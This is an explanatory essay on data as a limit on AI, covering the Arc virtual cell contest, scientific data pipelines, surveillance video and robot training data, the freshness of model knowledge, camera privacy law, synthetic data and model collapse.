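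DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new ones. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, and the next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.34. Illumina credits both its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines, and a new algorithm, but the contest could not separate their effects. Two independent researchers came second using only public data, after cleaning and aligning 222 datasets from 128 studies, which suggests that careful preparation can replace a lot of new measurement.

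The predictions were too uniform. Measured responses of different cell lines to the same gene had a similarity of 0.55, while the responses predicted by the top ten models had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but little about how they differ. They also predicted too many changes. The winning model typically predicted that about 500 genes would respond where experiments showed a few dozen. An adviser to the Arc Institute said that current models add little to looking up the measurement in another cell line.

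Several organizations are now paying for more data. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organization, committed $500 million over five years and says an accurate model of the cell will take orders of magnitude more data than exists. Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc Institute, and Biohub plan an open dataset of over 120 million cells covering 225,000 combinations of drug and patient, or about 530 cells each. The contest results support covering more cell types more strongly than they support adding cells of the same types.

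### Collisions, stars and satellites

Particle physicists have to throw most of their data away. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second in the largest detectors. At about a megabyte per crossing, storing everything would take 40 terabytes a second, matching the size of DeepSeek's training set every five seconds. Fast electronics and then software select the crossings that look interesting and keep on the order of a thousand a second, or one in 40,000. Over 10 million seconds of running in a year, the saved data still comes to about 10 petabytes.

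The selection could cause systematic error. If an unknown particle left traces that no filter was designed to catch, no later analysis could recover the evidence. To guard against this, physicists also keep a small random sample of collisions. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of collisions. An upgrade due around 2030 should eventually deliver about ten times as much data, which would cut random errors by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For some quantities, most of the remaining error will then come from uncertainty about the detector or the theory.

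Astronomers keep nearly everything their cameras record. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile takes about 20 terabytes of images a night, so ten nights produce as many bytes as DeepSeek's training set. Its software compares each image with earlier ones and can send out millions of alerts a night about objects that have moved or changed in brightness. But to learn what an exploding star is made of, astronomers need its spectrum, usually from another telescope, and they can obtain spectra for only a small share of the alerts. A better system for choosing which objects to follow up would help a great deal, even without new instruments.

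Earth observation has a similar imbalance. Europe's Sentinel satellites send down well over 10 terabytes of data a day, and the Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every five days at a resolution of 10 metres. These images record reflected light. To convert that into tonnes of wheat or carbon, someone has to weigh the crop or measure the trees on sample plots. Such plots are far scarcer in some countries than in others, so a model can have petabytes of images of a region and hardly any measurements to check its conclusions against.

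### Results that do not hold up

AI systems get many measurements only through published papers, and many published results are unreliable. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions, and the repetitions found effects about half as large on average. A similar project in cancer biology, finished in 2021, found effects typically 85% smaller than the originals. It had planned to repeat 193 experiments but managed only 50, partly because the papers left out necessary details. A failed repetition is a reason to trust the original result less, though it doesn't prove the result false, since the conditions may have differed.

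If 30% of published claims were wrong at random, a learner would need about six times as many claims as it would if all were correct. Real errors are biased toward positive results, because researchers and journals prefer them. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 for 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. A system that read every paper on these drugs would overestimate how well they work, and the missing trials were in the regulator's files.

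Chemists rarely publish failed reactions, so models have few examples of what doesn't work. In 2016 a team at Haverford College and Purdue University trained a model on both failed and successful reactions from old laboratory notebooks. Its suggestions for making new crystals succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. Many laboratories must have notebooks like these, and reading them would cost far less than repeating the work.

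A superintelligence could also judge papers better than most readers. Small samples, surprising claims and results that only just reach significance are all warning signs, and researchers who bet on the outcomes of replication projects have been right about 70% of the time. Such judgement reduces the share of wrong labels, but it can't supply results that nobody wrote down.

### Automated laboratories and the Genesis Mission

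Robots can address several of these problems because they work around the clock, follow the same procedure every time and record failures as readily as successes. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where AI-controlled robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials. In their view, its software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify compounds, often mistaking a known disordered material for a new ordered one. An automated laboratory that repeats such a mistake produces systematic errors faster than a person could.

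Automation is therefore most useful where a cheap and reliable check exists, such as whether a protein binds. Even then, it saves only some of the time an experiment takes, because robots can run a thousand cell cultures at once but the cells still divide at the same rate.

The Genesis Mission, launched by an American executive order in November 2025, is the largest national plan that combines these elements. The order directs the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, to build a platform joining federal scientific datasets with supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories. It gave the department 120 days to select initial datasets and plan how to add others from federally funded research, universities and approved companies, and 240 days to review which facilities could run AI-directed experiments. Much of the data already exists, so the first gains would come from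 making it accessible, putting it in common formats and describing how each measurement was made. New measurements depend on the robotic laboratories, which take longer to build than a database.

### Which fields are short of what

Astronomy, Earth observation and genome sequencing have more data than anyone has analysed well, and a very capable system could make discoveries there quickly. It could do the same by comparing existing clinical trials, notebooks and public cell experiments. Cell biology, toxicology and much of chemistry have too few measurements. In these fields, a better analyst would mainly choose better experiments, which laboratories would still have to carry out. High-energy physics needs machines that take decades to plan and build.

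Time is the limit in research on ageing, child development and the long-term effects of drugs. Following ten thousand people for one year doesn't show what a treatment does after twenty years. Mice live only two or three years, so researchers can study their whole lives quickly, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Researchers can also look for an earlier sign, such as a chemical in the blood that predicts later illness, but they have to confirm that changing the sign also changes the illness.

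Samples collected years ago can save some of this waiting. UK Biobank recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and stored samples of their blood, and health records show what has happened to them since. A researcher with a new idea about ageing can test the old samples and compare the results with up to twenty years of illness and death. No such samples exist for a drug that nobody has taken yet, so its effect on ageing would take many years to confirm.

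## Cameras, robots and other live sensors

The world has around a billion security cameras, which record whatever passes in front of them, whereas laboratories and telescopes collect data on questions that somebody has chosen to study. The cameras produce far more data than all the text on the web, but most of the footage shows nothing happening, and a model would have to process it to learn from it. Video also leaves out much of what a robot needs to know, such as how hard to grip.

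### A billion cameras

The figure of a billion cameras comes from the market research firm IHS Markit, which expected the world to reach it by the end of 2021. Comparitech, a website that reviews privacy and security products, repeats the figure and places 700 million of the cameras in China, but warns that estimates vary widely. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion for 2030, so a billion is probably the right order of magnitude.

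The number of tokens in a video depends on the model, as it does for text. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, gives 70 tokens per frame as the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at high resolution. In early 2025, according to *How does Gemini process videos?*, Gemini used 258. At 70 tokens a frame and one frame a second, which is Gemini's usual rate, a billion cameras yield

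10⁹ × 70 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ tokens a year.

This is about 7,000 times the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. High resolution would raise the figure to 8.8 × 10¹⁸ tokens, about 29,000 times the usable public text.

At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on a year of this video would take

6 × 10¹² × 2.2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10³¹ operations,

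or about 5 × 10³¹ at high resolution. Developers rarely publish how much computing their largest models take. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. If the largest runs of 2026 took ten times as many, one of them could process what the billion cameras record in a little over three hours. Epoch AI has also projected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, and that would cover five and a half days.

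With raw video, computing power runs out long before data. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, training on the full year would cost $13 trillion. Storage would be a problem too. At 2 megabits a second, a common rate for compressed surveillance video, the cameras produce about 8 zettabytes a year, and the world's data centres may hold less than 11 zettabytes in total.

Nobody would train on all of it, because a camera above a car park records nearly the same picture 31 million times a year. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Gemini can use up to 88% fewer tokens when it chooses which frames of a video to load. That saving is for answering a question about a video, when most frames are irrelevant, so it is weak evidence of how much footage training could skip. For fixed cameras, the share skipped could be much higher. If one second in a thousand shows something new, the year's footage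 comes down to 2.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about seven times the text stock, and training on it would fit within Epoch AI's projection for 2030. If only one second in ten thousand shows something new, the cameras supply less than the text stock.

Scanning the whole year of video to find those seconds would take a small model with 100 million parameters about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly as many as it took to train Grok 4, although chips inside the cameras could do some of the processing. The selected video would still have poor coverage, because security cameras record a great deal of walking, parking and shopping, mostly in one country, and hardly any surgery or carpentry.

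### What models have learned from video

Video on the internet is more varied, and models have used only a little of it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model trained on over a million hours of video. That is less than 0.05% of the 10 trillion seconds of public video that Epoch AI estimates exist.

V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. It predicts a compressed description of each missing part rather than its exact pixels, so it can learn to predict the path of a moving object without predicting every blade of grass behind it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from reconstructing every detail to learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. This approach is one way to avoid using parameters on the redundancy in video.

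Training on 22 million video clips instead of 2 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, less than the 1.5 points gained by tripling the size of the model. In a separate comparison, training on selected clips from the largest source gave accuracy 1.4 points higher than training on all of it. However, the team selected clips that resembled the training sets of several of the tests, so part of this gain may come from a better match to the tests.

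Internet video shows what happens but contains no record of a robot's movements. Assran and colleagues added this information using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the position of its gripper in each frame. The result was a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after a given action. The system compares many possible movements, makes the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal, and then plans again.

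The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arm grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it moved a cup to a new place in 80%. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15%, 0% and 15% of attempts at the same tasks. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps and try several camera positions by hand. They also tested a version of Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company NVIDIA that had trained on 20 million hours of video. It was worse at handling objects and took 4 minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for the team's own model. The extra video didn't make up for the other differences between the two models, but there are too many of those differences to conclude that it was useless.

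Dreamer 4, a 2025 world model of the game Minecraft, also needed few recorded actions. It trained on about 2,500 hours of gameplay, with mouse and keyboard records for just 100 of those hours, and learned most of what a version with complete records learned. Both results fit the distinction between seeing and doing. Passive video can teach a model how things usually move, and a small amount of action data then connects those movements to their causes.

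Newer world models are more ambitious, but their developers publish less about the data. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes. DeepMind has not said how many hours of video the model was trained on. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* describes Cosmos 3, which combines generating scenes, reasoning about images and simulating actions in one model.

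NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a model from November 2026, predicts future video and a robot's next actions together. By NVIDIA's figures, reported in the Russian news article *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), it trained on 402,730 hours of first-person video filmed by people as they worked, 10,184 hours of people using a handheld gripper, and 23,500 hours of people steering robots by remote control. Adding the human video raised success on a real robot from 50% to 70%. In a test of 50 tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations on the robot being tested, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Once a model has learned enough from video, it can learn a new task from a few minutes of data.

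### The 100,000-year gap

Training a robot usually takes recordings that pair what it sees with what its motors do, and people have to produce these on purpose. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. (At 250 words a minute, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens alone would take about 190,000 years.) The largest set of robot demonstrations that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken about a year to collect. At that pace, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as chatbots have.

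Data collection has sped up a great deal since then, mainly because companies have started recording people instead of robots. Remote control is slow, and each operator needs a robot. Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand* reports that China had 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025, and describes operators with fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive movements. A person wearing a camera can do the task directly, without a robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, growing by 10,000 hours a week, and by April 2026 the company had half a million.

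Others have collected similar amounts. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of people using handheld grippers in over 1,700 settings, then on a smaller set that included 7,200 hours from real robots. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a million hours of recordings that track the wearer's head and hands, and NVIDIA has released a tenth of them. LiberAI (2026), a robotics company, reports 2.2 million hours. The largest public dataset of robots themselves performing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data*.

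| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (public) | robots performing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 | Understanding AI |
| GR00T 2, remote-control part | people steering robots | 23,500 | 2.7 | *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage | people using handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 | Xiaomi |
| GEN-1 | people wearing recording devices | 500,000 | 57 | Generalist AI |
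| Human-1M | first-person video with tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 | O’Shei |
| Liber-0 | mostly human video from the web | 2,200,000 | 251 | LiberAI |

By this count, the gap shrank from a factor of 100,000 to about 400 in little more than a year. Most of the reduction comes from a looser definition of robot data, since the largest set of recordings from actual robots in the table totals less than three years. If the largest tracked collection doubled every year from its current million hours, it would reach 100,000 years in about a decade.

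Robots may also not need that much data. Goldberg's 100,000 years is the amount that language models happen to use, and a robot can get much of its knowledge about objects and instructions from a language model. It needs demonstrations mainly to learn how to move.

### Resolution, touch and smell

An hour of ordinary video teaches a robot less than an hour of detailed recordings. O'Shei points out that pictures of hands show what a person is trying to do but not the forces in the joints or what the fingers feel. LiberAI found that a model first trained on 10,000 hours of data from its motion-tracking glove did better on robot tasks than one trained on 2 million hours of web video. LiberAI has an interest in this result because it developed the glove, but the 200-fold difference in hours is large enough to suggest that fidelity matters a great deal here.

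Resolution is part of the problem. Assran and colleagues used frames 256 pixels wide. If such a frame shows a table one metre across, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Frame rate matters too. At one frame a second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves 28 metres between frames. Finer sampling in space or time solves this but multiplies the data, so a system would do best to record at low resolution most of the time and increase it when something changes.

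Video can't show how hard a hand is pressing, however high its resolution. People who steer robots by remote control often can't feel what the robot touches, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, so their recordings of delicate work tend to be poor. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a kitchen where volunteers chop and pour while wearing sensors that record fingertip pressure, muscle movements and the direction of gaze. Such recordings come closest to what an apprentice learns by touch, but no archive of them approaches the scale of internet video.

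Smell has even less data, and no device records it as a microphone records sound. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google trained a model on about 5,000 molecules with written descriptions of their smells. For several hundred new molecules, the model's descriptions were closer to a trained panel's average than the typical panelist's were. A few thousand examples can therefore be enough to predict the smells of single molecules fairly well. But the smell of a kitchen or a sick patient is a mixture of hundreds of molecules, and covering such mixtures would take far more measurements.

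### How robots improve with data

Generalist AI fitted a scaling law to its robot models,

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next action on a given task, D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants for that task. The error fell on all 16 sets of tasks that the company tried. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to benefit. The company concluded that robotics is no longer limited by data.

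That goes too far, because the formula can't hold indefinitely. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, it has no floor, so it implies that enough data would remove all error. But two people folding the same shirt move differently, so some error will always remain. A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee a proportionate rise in completed tasks. On the page for an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA reports that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion. If every doubling of the data gave the same proportional gain, each would raise completion by about 17%, and the gains would have to shrink as completion approached 100%.

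*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the technical report on Xiaomi's model, also found that error fell steadily as data grew from about 2,500 to 20,000 hours. The team had 100,000 hours of data but did not have the computing budget to repeat the experiment with all of it. Computing power can therefore be a tighter limit than data even in robotics, where data is scarcest.

The best results so far are on narrow tasks. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 averages 99% success on a set of tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot data for each. GEN-1's predecessor averaged 64%, and models without pretraining averaged 19%. The company acknowledges that other tasks it has tried do not reach this level. Liber-0 attempted 60 varied tasks without a demonstration of any, and succeeded in 36% of attempts. Its success rate was 63.5% on picking up and putting down objects, but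 10.5% on the hardest group of tasks.

The robots' bodies are probably not what holds them back. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours and then use it for tasks that current models fail at after millions of hours of demonstrations.

### Simulation and engineering

Simulated robots can practise thousands of times faster than real ones. OpenAI used the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, according to Construction Physics. Nearly every company that makes humanoid robots uses simulation to teach them to walk. Understanding AI reports that the robotics company Skild trained a model in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and that the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

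Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Goldberg explains that handling depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces, which nobody can measure or model accurately enough. A robot can also make millions of attempts without succeeding by accident, so reinforcement learning has no success to reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail in about 50 hours with hand-designed hints, and in about 6 hours after it saw 25 human demonstrations.

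Developers can compensate for an inaccurate simulator by varying friction, lighting and object shapes from one attempt to the next, because the real world may then fall within the range. A group at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of demonstrations in 94,200 simulated environments, and its model could then do simple tasks with a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The group did not attempt tasks with tight-fitting parts or things that change shape, such as cloth and rope. By November 2026, researchers were starting to use simulation for some of these tasks. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the use of NVIDIA's simulators to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Still, most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation would be enough.

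Goldberg proposes combining learning with older engineering methods, such as geometric planning and hand-designed control, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The robots can then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years as its machines sorted over 100 million packages. This approach does more to increase the amount of data than the range of tasks it covers, since data from sorting packages contains very little about folding laundry. Goldberg expects companies to expand from one skill to a related one, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them.

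In a 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT argued that systems without explicit models may work for a time and then suddenly fail. Daniela Rus replied that many household tasks can't be derived from physics. These views conflict less than the debate format suggested, because a robot with built-in geometry and physics has less to learn and can learn the rest from data.

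### Twenty hours and ten billion miles

Driving is the best-known example of how much more practice machines need than people. A teenager needs about 20 hours to learn, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. By 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had covered about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software on. The essay argues that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training, the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

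That holds for Tesla but not for Waymo's real miles. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is 330 million hours, or 3,800 times as many, while Waymo's is 6.7 million, only 76 times as many. Waymo had also driven 10 billion simulated miles by 2019, and counting those would put it level with Tesla. The companies train on selected parts of what their cars record, so none of these totals is the size of a training set.

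The comparison also makes the machines look worse than they are, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice is not yet a good driver. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. And some of the miles are driven to prove that the cars are safe, not to train them. If a car drives n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below 3/n per mile. There is about one death per 80 million miles on American roads, so a company needs about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars are safer than average, even if they drive perfectly.

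Part of the remaining gap may come from the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. The car can't rely on a larger model in a data centre for every decision, because a dropped connection could be fatal. Small models need more data to reach a given level of performance and can stop improving altogether, as Generalist AI found with its smallest robot models. If so, a much larger model could learn to drive from far fewer miles.

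No one has demonstrated this. A developer could train a very large model on a small amount of driving data and test it in simulation, where it doesn't have to run on a car's computer. Until a model passes such a test, Byrnes is still right that no known algorithm learns to drive in 30 hours, whatever its earlier training.

### Keeping up with the world

For many facts, the freshness of data matters more than the amount. A model's knowledge starts to go out of date at its training cutoff. If facts of a certain kind last m years on average and change at random, the share that is wrong after t years is

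1 − e^(−t/m).

If government ministers stay in office for five years on average, a model's information would be out of date for roughly 18% of them one year after its training cutoff. The share would be roughly 86% for prices that last six months on average, and almost zero for the lengths of rivers. A model's real cutoff can also be earlier than its official one. Cheng and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found in 2024 that models' knowledge often matched older versions of documents than their stated cutoffs implied, partly because recent web crawls contain many old pages.

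Looking things up solves most of this with little data, since a list of every current government minister in the world would fit in a few megabytes. But before it searches, a model has to recognize that a fact may have changed. Even after looking up the current finance minister, it may still base its analysis on the previous minister's policies.

The alternative is to keep training the finished model. Training it only on new text overwrites parameters that stored older knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data with the new. Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for models with up to 10 billion parameters, this can match retraining from scratch on all the data. Replaying 5% old text was enough when the new text was also English, but they used 25% when it was German. Replay saves a lot of computation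 because each update reprocesses only some of the old data instead of all of it.

Replaying old text also repeats facts that have since changed. To teach a model the new prime minister's name while preserving its other knowledge, a developer has to label documents with their dates or filter out the outdated ones. Researchers can also edit a single fact by changing selected parameters directly, but related facts often stay unchanged. A model may name the new prime minister and then give the previous one's spouse.

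Continual training suits slow changes, such as new scientific methods and new words. A system that has to locate a pedestrian will always need a sensor, because no training update could arrive in time.

### Permission to record

In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free. According to Understanding AI, the cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. These firms need data from homes more than from almost anywhere else, but homes are also where people have the strongest reasons to keep cameras out. A cleaner can agree to wear a camera, but the recording also shows the family's belongings and anyone who walks in.

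In the EU, video of identifiable people is personal data. Companies that record it for security cannot freely reuse it for another purpose, and have to delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that data protection law applies even to a camera on a private house if it films the street. The AI Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras.

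China's 2021 privacy law allows images from cameras in public places to be used only for public security, unless the people in them separately consent. Comparitech repeats figures that put 70% of the billion cameras in China, so the law, read literally, prohibits training commercial models on most of the cameras' video without consent. The law restricts the state much less. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they scan someone's face.

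Live camera access is a more serious worry than training, because a system watching many cameras at once can follow a person across a city. Police forces are already linking private cameras. Comparitech reports that police in Bangalore have mapped over 535,000 public and private cameras, and that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Office has direct access to live feeds from 2,900. The International Bar Association's *The evolution of surveillance technology* reports that migrants' rights campaigners are alarmed by towers on England's southeast coast that use AI to detect and track people.

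Cameras could protect privacy by processing video themselves and sending out only a short description, such as "two people carried a table through the door". This would also remove nearly all the redundancy in the video. A city planner could learn a lot from such descriptions, but a robot could not use them to learn how the people held the table.

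## Data that AI systems make for themselves

AI systems already make much of their own training data, including almost half of the K2-Horizon corpus. A language model can write a trillion tokens without recordings, lab experiments or anyone's consent, and a chess program can play itself millions of times overnight.

It may seem that a system can't learn anything new from its own output. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. If W is the state of the world, D is some data about it, and S is synthetic data that a program makes from D alone, then

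I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. No amount of text generated from an encyclopedia can reveal a birthday that the encyclopedia leaves out.

Synthetic data can still help in two ways. It can add information from outside D, such as a test result or the output of another model. It can also make explicit what D only implies. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, so an ideal reasoner would not need to see any games. Real players learn a lot from games because they cannot calculate everything that follows from the rules.

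### Rewriting existing text

Developers often have a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. Any information the rewrites add must come from what that model already knows. Rewrites that add no information may still help by presenting a fact in several forms, since models often store a fact but cannot recall it when a question phrases it differently.

In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can gain without help from a stronger one. They searched a collection of web text for pairs of related documents and trained a model to generate one document of each pair from the other. They then used it to write new documents based on the whole collection. For example, it produced an essay on espresso machines from a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego.

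In the smaller of the two main experiments in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens but had only 10 billion different tokens of real text. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the score to 50.0%, while training on 200 billion different real tokens gave 53.2%. The synthetic text therefore provided 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. The paper's final version reports up to 60% for this share.

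Other measurements are less favourable. In a run five times as long, synthetic text accounted for 48% of the gain on the question-answering tests but only about a sixth of the improvement in predicting unseen web text. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 8.7% of those from the larger, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The comparison also matched the number of training tokens, so it did not count the computing needed to write the synthetic documents.

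Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include that cost. Their scaling law extends the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T),

where R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites and T is the amount of distinct natural text. The floor E now depends on R, because rewrites differ in style and content from the text used to test the model. F is a penalty for repeating natural text. If the rewriting model has N_r parameters, the total number of operations is about

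6ND + 4N_r × R × D.

The second term covers reading each original and writing the new version. If the rewriter and the target model each have 1.7 billion parameters, rewriting a token adds two thirds to the computation needed to train on it. If the target model has 22 billion parameters, rewriting adds only 5%. This helps explain why the best share of rewrites rose with total computation, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²².

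The team checked the forecast by training four models at the larger budget, and the one with 32% rewrites was the best at predicting general text. It also did better than the model that wrote the rewrites on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the training compute, although the rewriter was slightly better on average. A model can thus surpass the model that wrote part of its training data, at least on some kinds of text. For mathematics and code, training on rewrites alone worked best. The rewriter was trained on specialized collections in those fields, so its rewrites probably contained knowledge that the original web pages lacked.

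The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to rewrite its training text. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation with 5 billion tokens of natural text and a rewriter the same size as the target model. The rewriter was trained for one pass over the same text and learned to rewrite from only 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Even so, mixtures of natural and rewritten text beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with enough computing for three passes over the natural text to 71% with enough for 24. The gain from adding rewrites was smaller with a different collection of natural text. The natural-text runs overfitted after only three passes, so the gain might also shrink against a baseline with the strong regularization that Kim and colleagues used.

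### Training on patterns without words

Some synthetic data contains no facts about the world. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of 12-by-12 grids whose cells change step by step. A small neural network with random parameters sets the rule for each sequence, so a model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict later ones. The team discarded sequences that a compression program could shrink by half or more, because their patterns were too simple.

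Training on 164 million tokens of these patterns before ordinary text lowered perplexity by about 4% to 6% in most comparisons. Models trained this way needed up to 1.6 times less training to reach a given loss. The patterns even worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned general skills, such as finding a hidden rule and keeping track of distant parts of a sequence.

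*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of the gain, at 5.4%, but found that it depended on the random values the parameters start with. Smaller starting values for the parameters that represent tokens improved both models, and the one trained without the patterns improved enough to close the gap. Under a fixed computing budget, using some of it on the patterns never gave a lower loss on natural text than using all of it on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they moved on to language.

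Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when the patterns were added to 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but it disappeared by 1 billion tokens. The smaller amounts are close to what a child hears, so artificial patterns might supply a little of what evolution gives people. For a developer with trillions of tokens, the patterns currently look like a poor use of computing.

### Model collapse

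Training repeatedly on model output can also destroy information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models first lose rare parts of the original data. Later, their output becomes uniform and little like the original data.

Collapse can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 contains a certain dialect word. A model learns the exact frequencies and writes 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them contains the word is

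(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%.

If each new model trains only on sentences generated by the previous one, a word missing from those sentences can never return. A word that starts in one sentence has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A word that starts in ten sentences will almost certainly survive the first round, but its chance of disappearing is 18% within ten rounds and about 82% within a hundred.

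The obvious remedy is to keep the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output.

They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the squared error of the first model 1. If each model trains only on the latest synthetic batch, every generation adds another 1. If all batches stay in the dataset, the newest one makes up only 1/i of the data at generation i. Its noise then moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total can never exceed

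1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

| Training data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch, always the same size | 10 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic batch, growing each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Synthetic data can do harm even when the error has a limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mix of real and synthetic data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. In Gerstgrasser's experiments with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the real pictures stayed in the dataset, and details such as glasses disappeared. Rare facts and small languages would be at risk in the same way.

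In practice, developers can keep old archives, filter new pages and choose how much synthetic text to add. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data. Collapse is therefore a bigger risk with new web text, which now mixes human and model writing, than with the existing stock. Roberts and colleagues took their natural text from web archives dated before 2023 to limit how much of it models had written.

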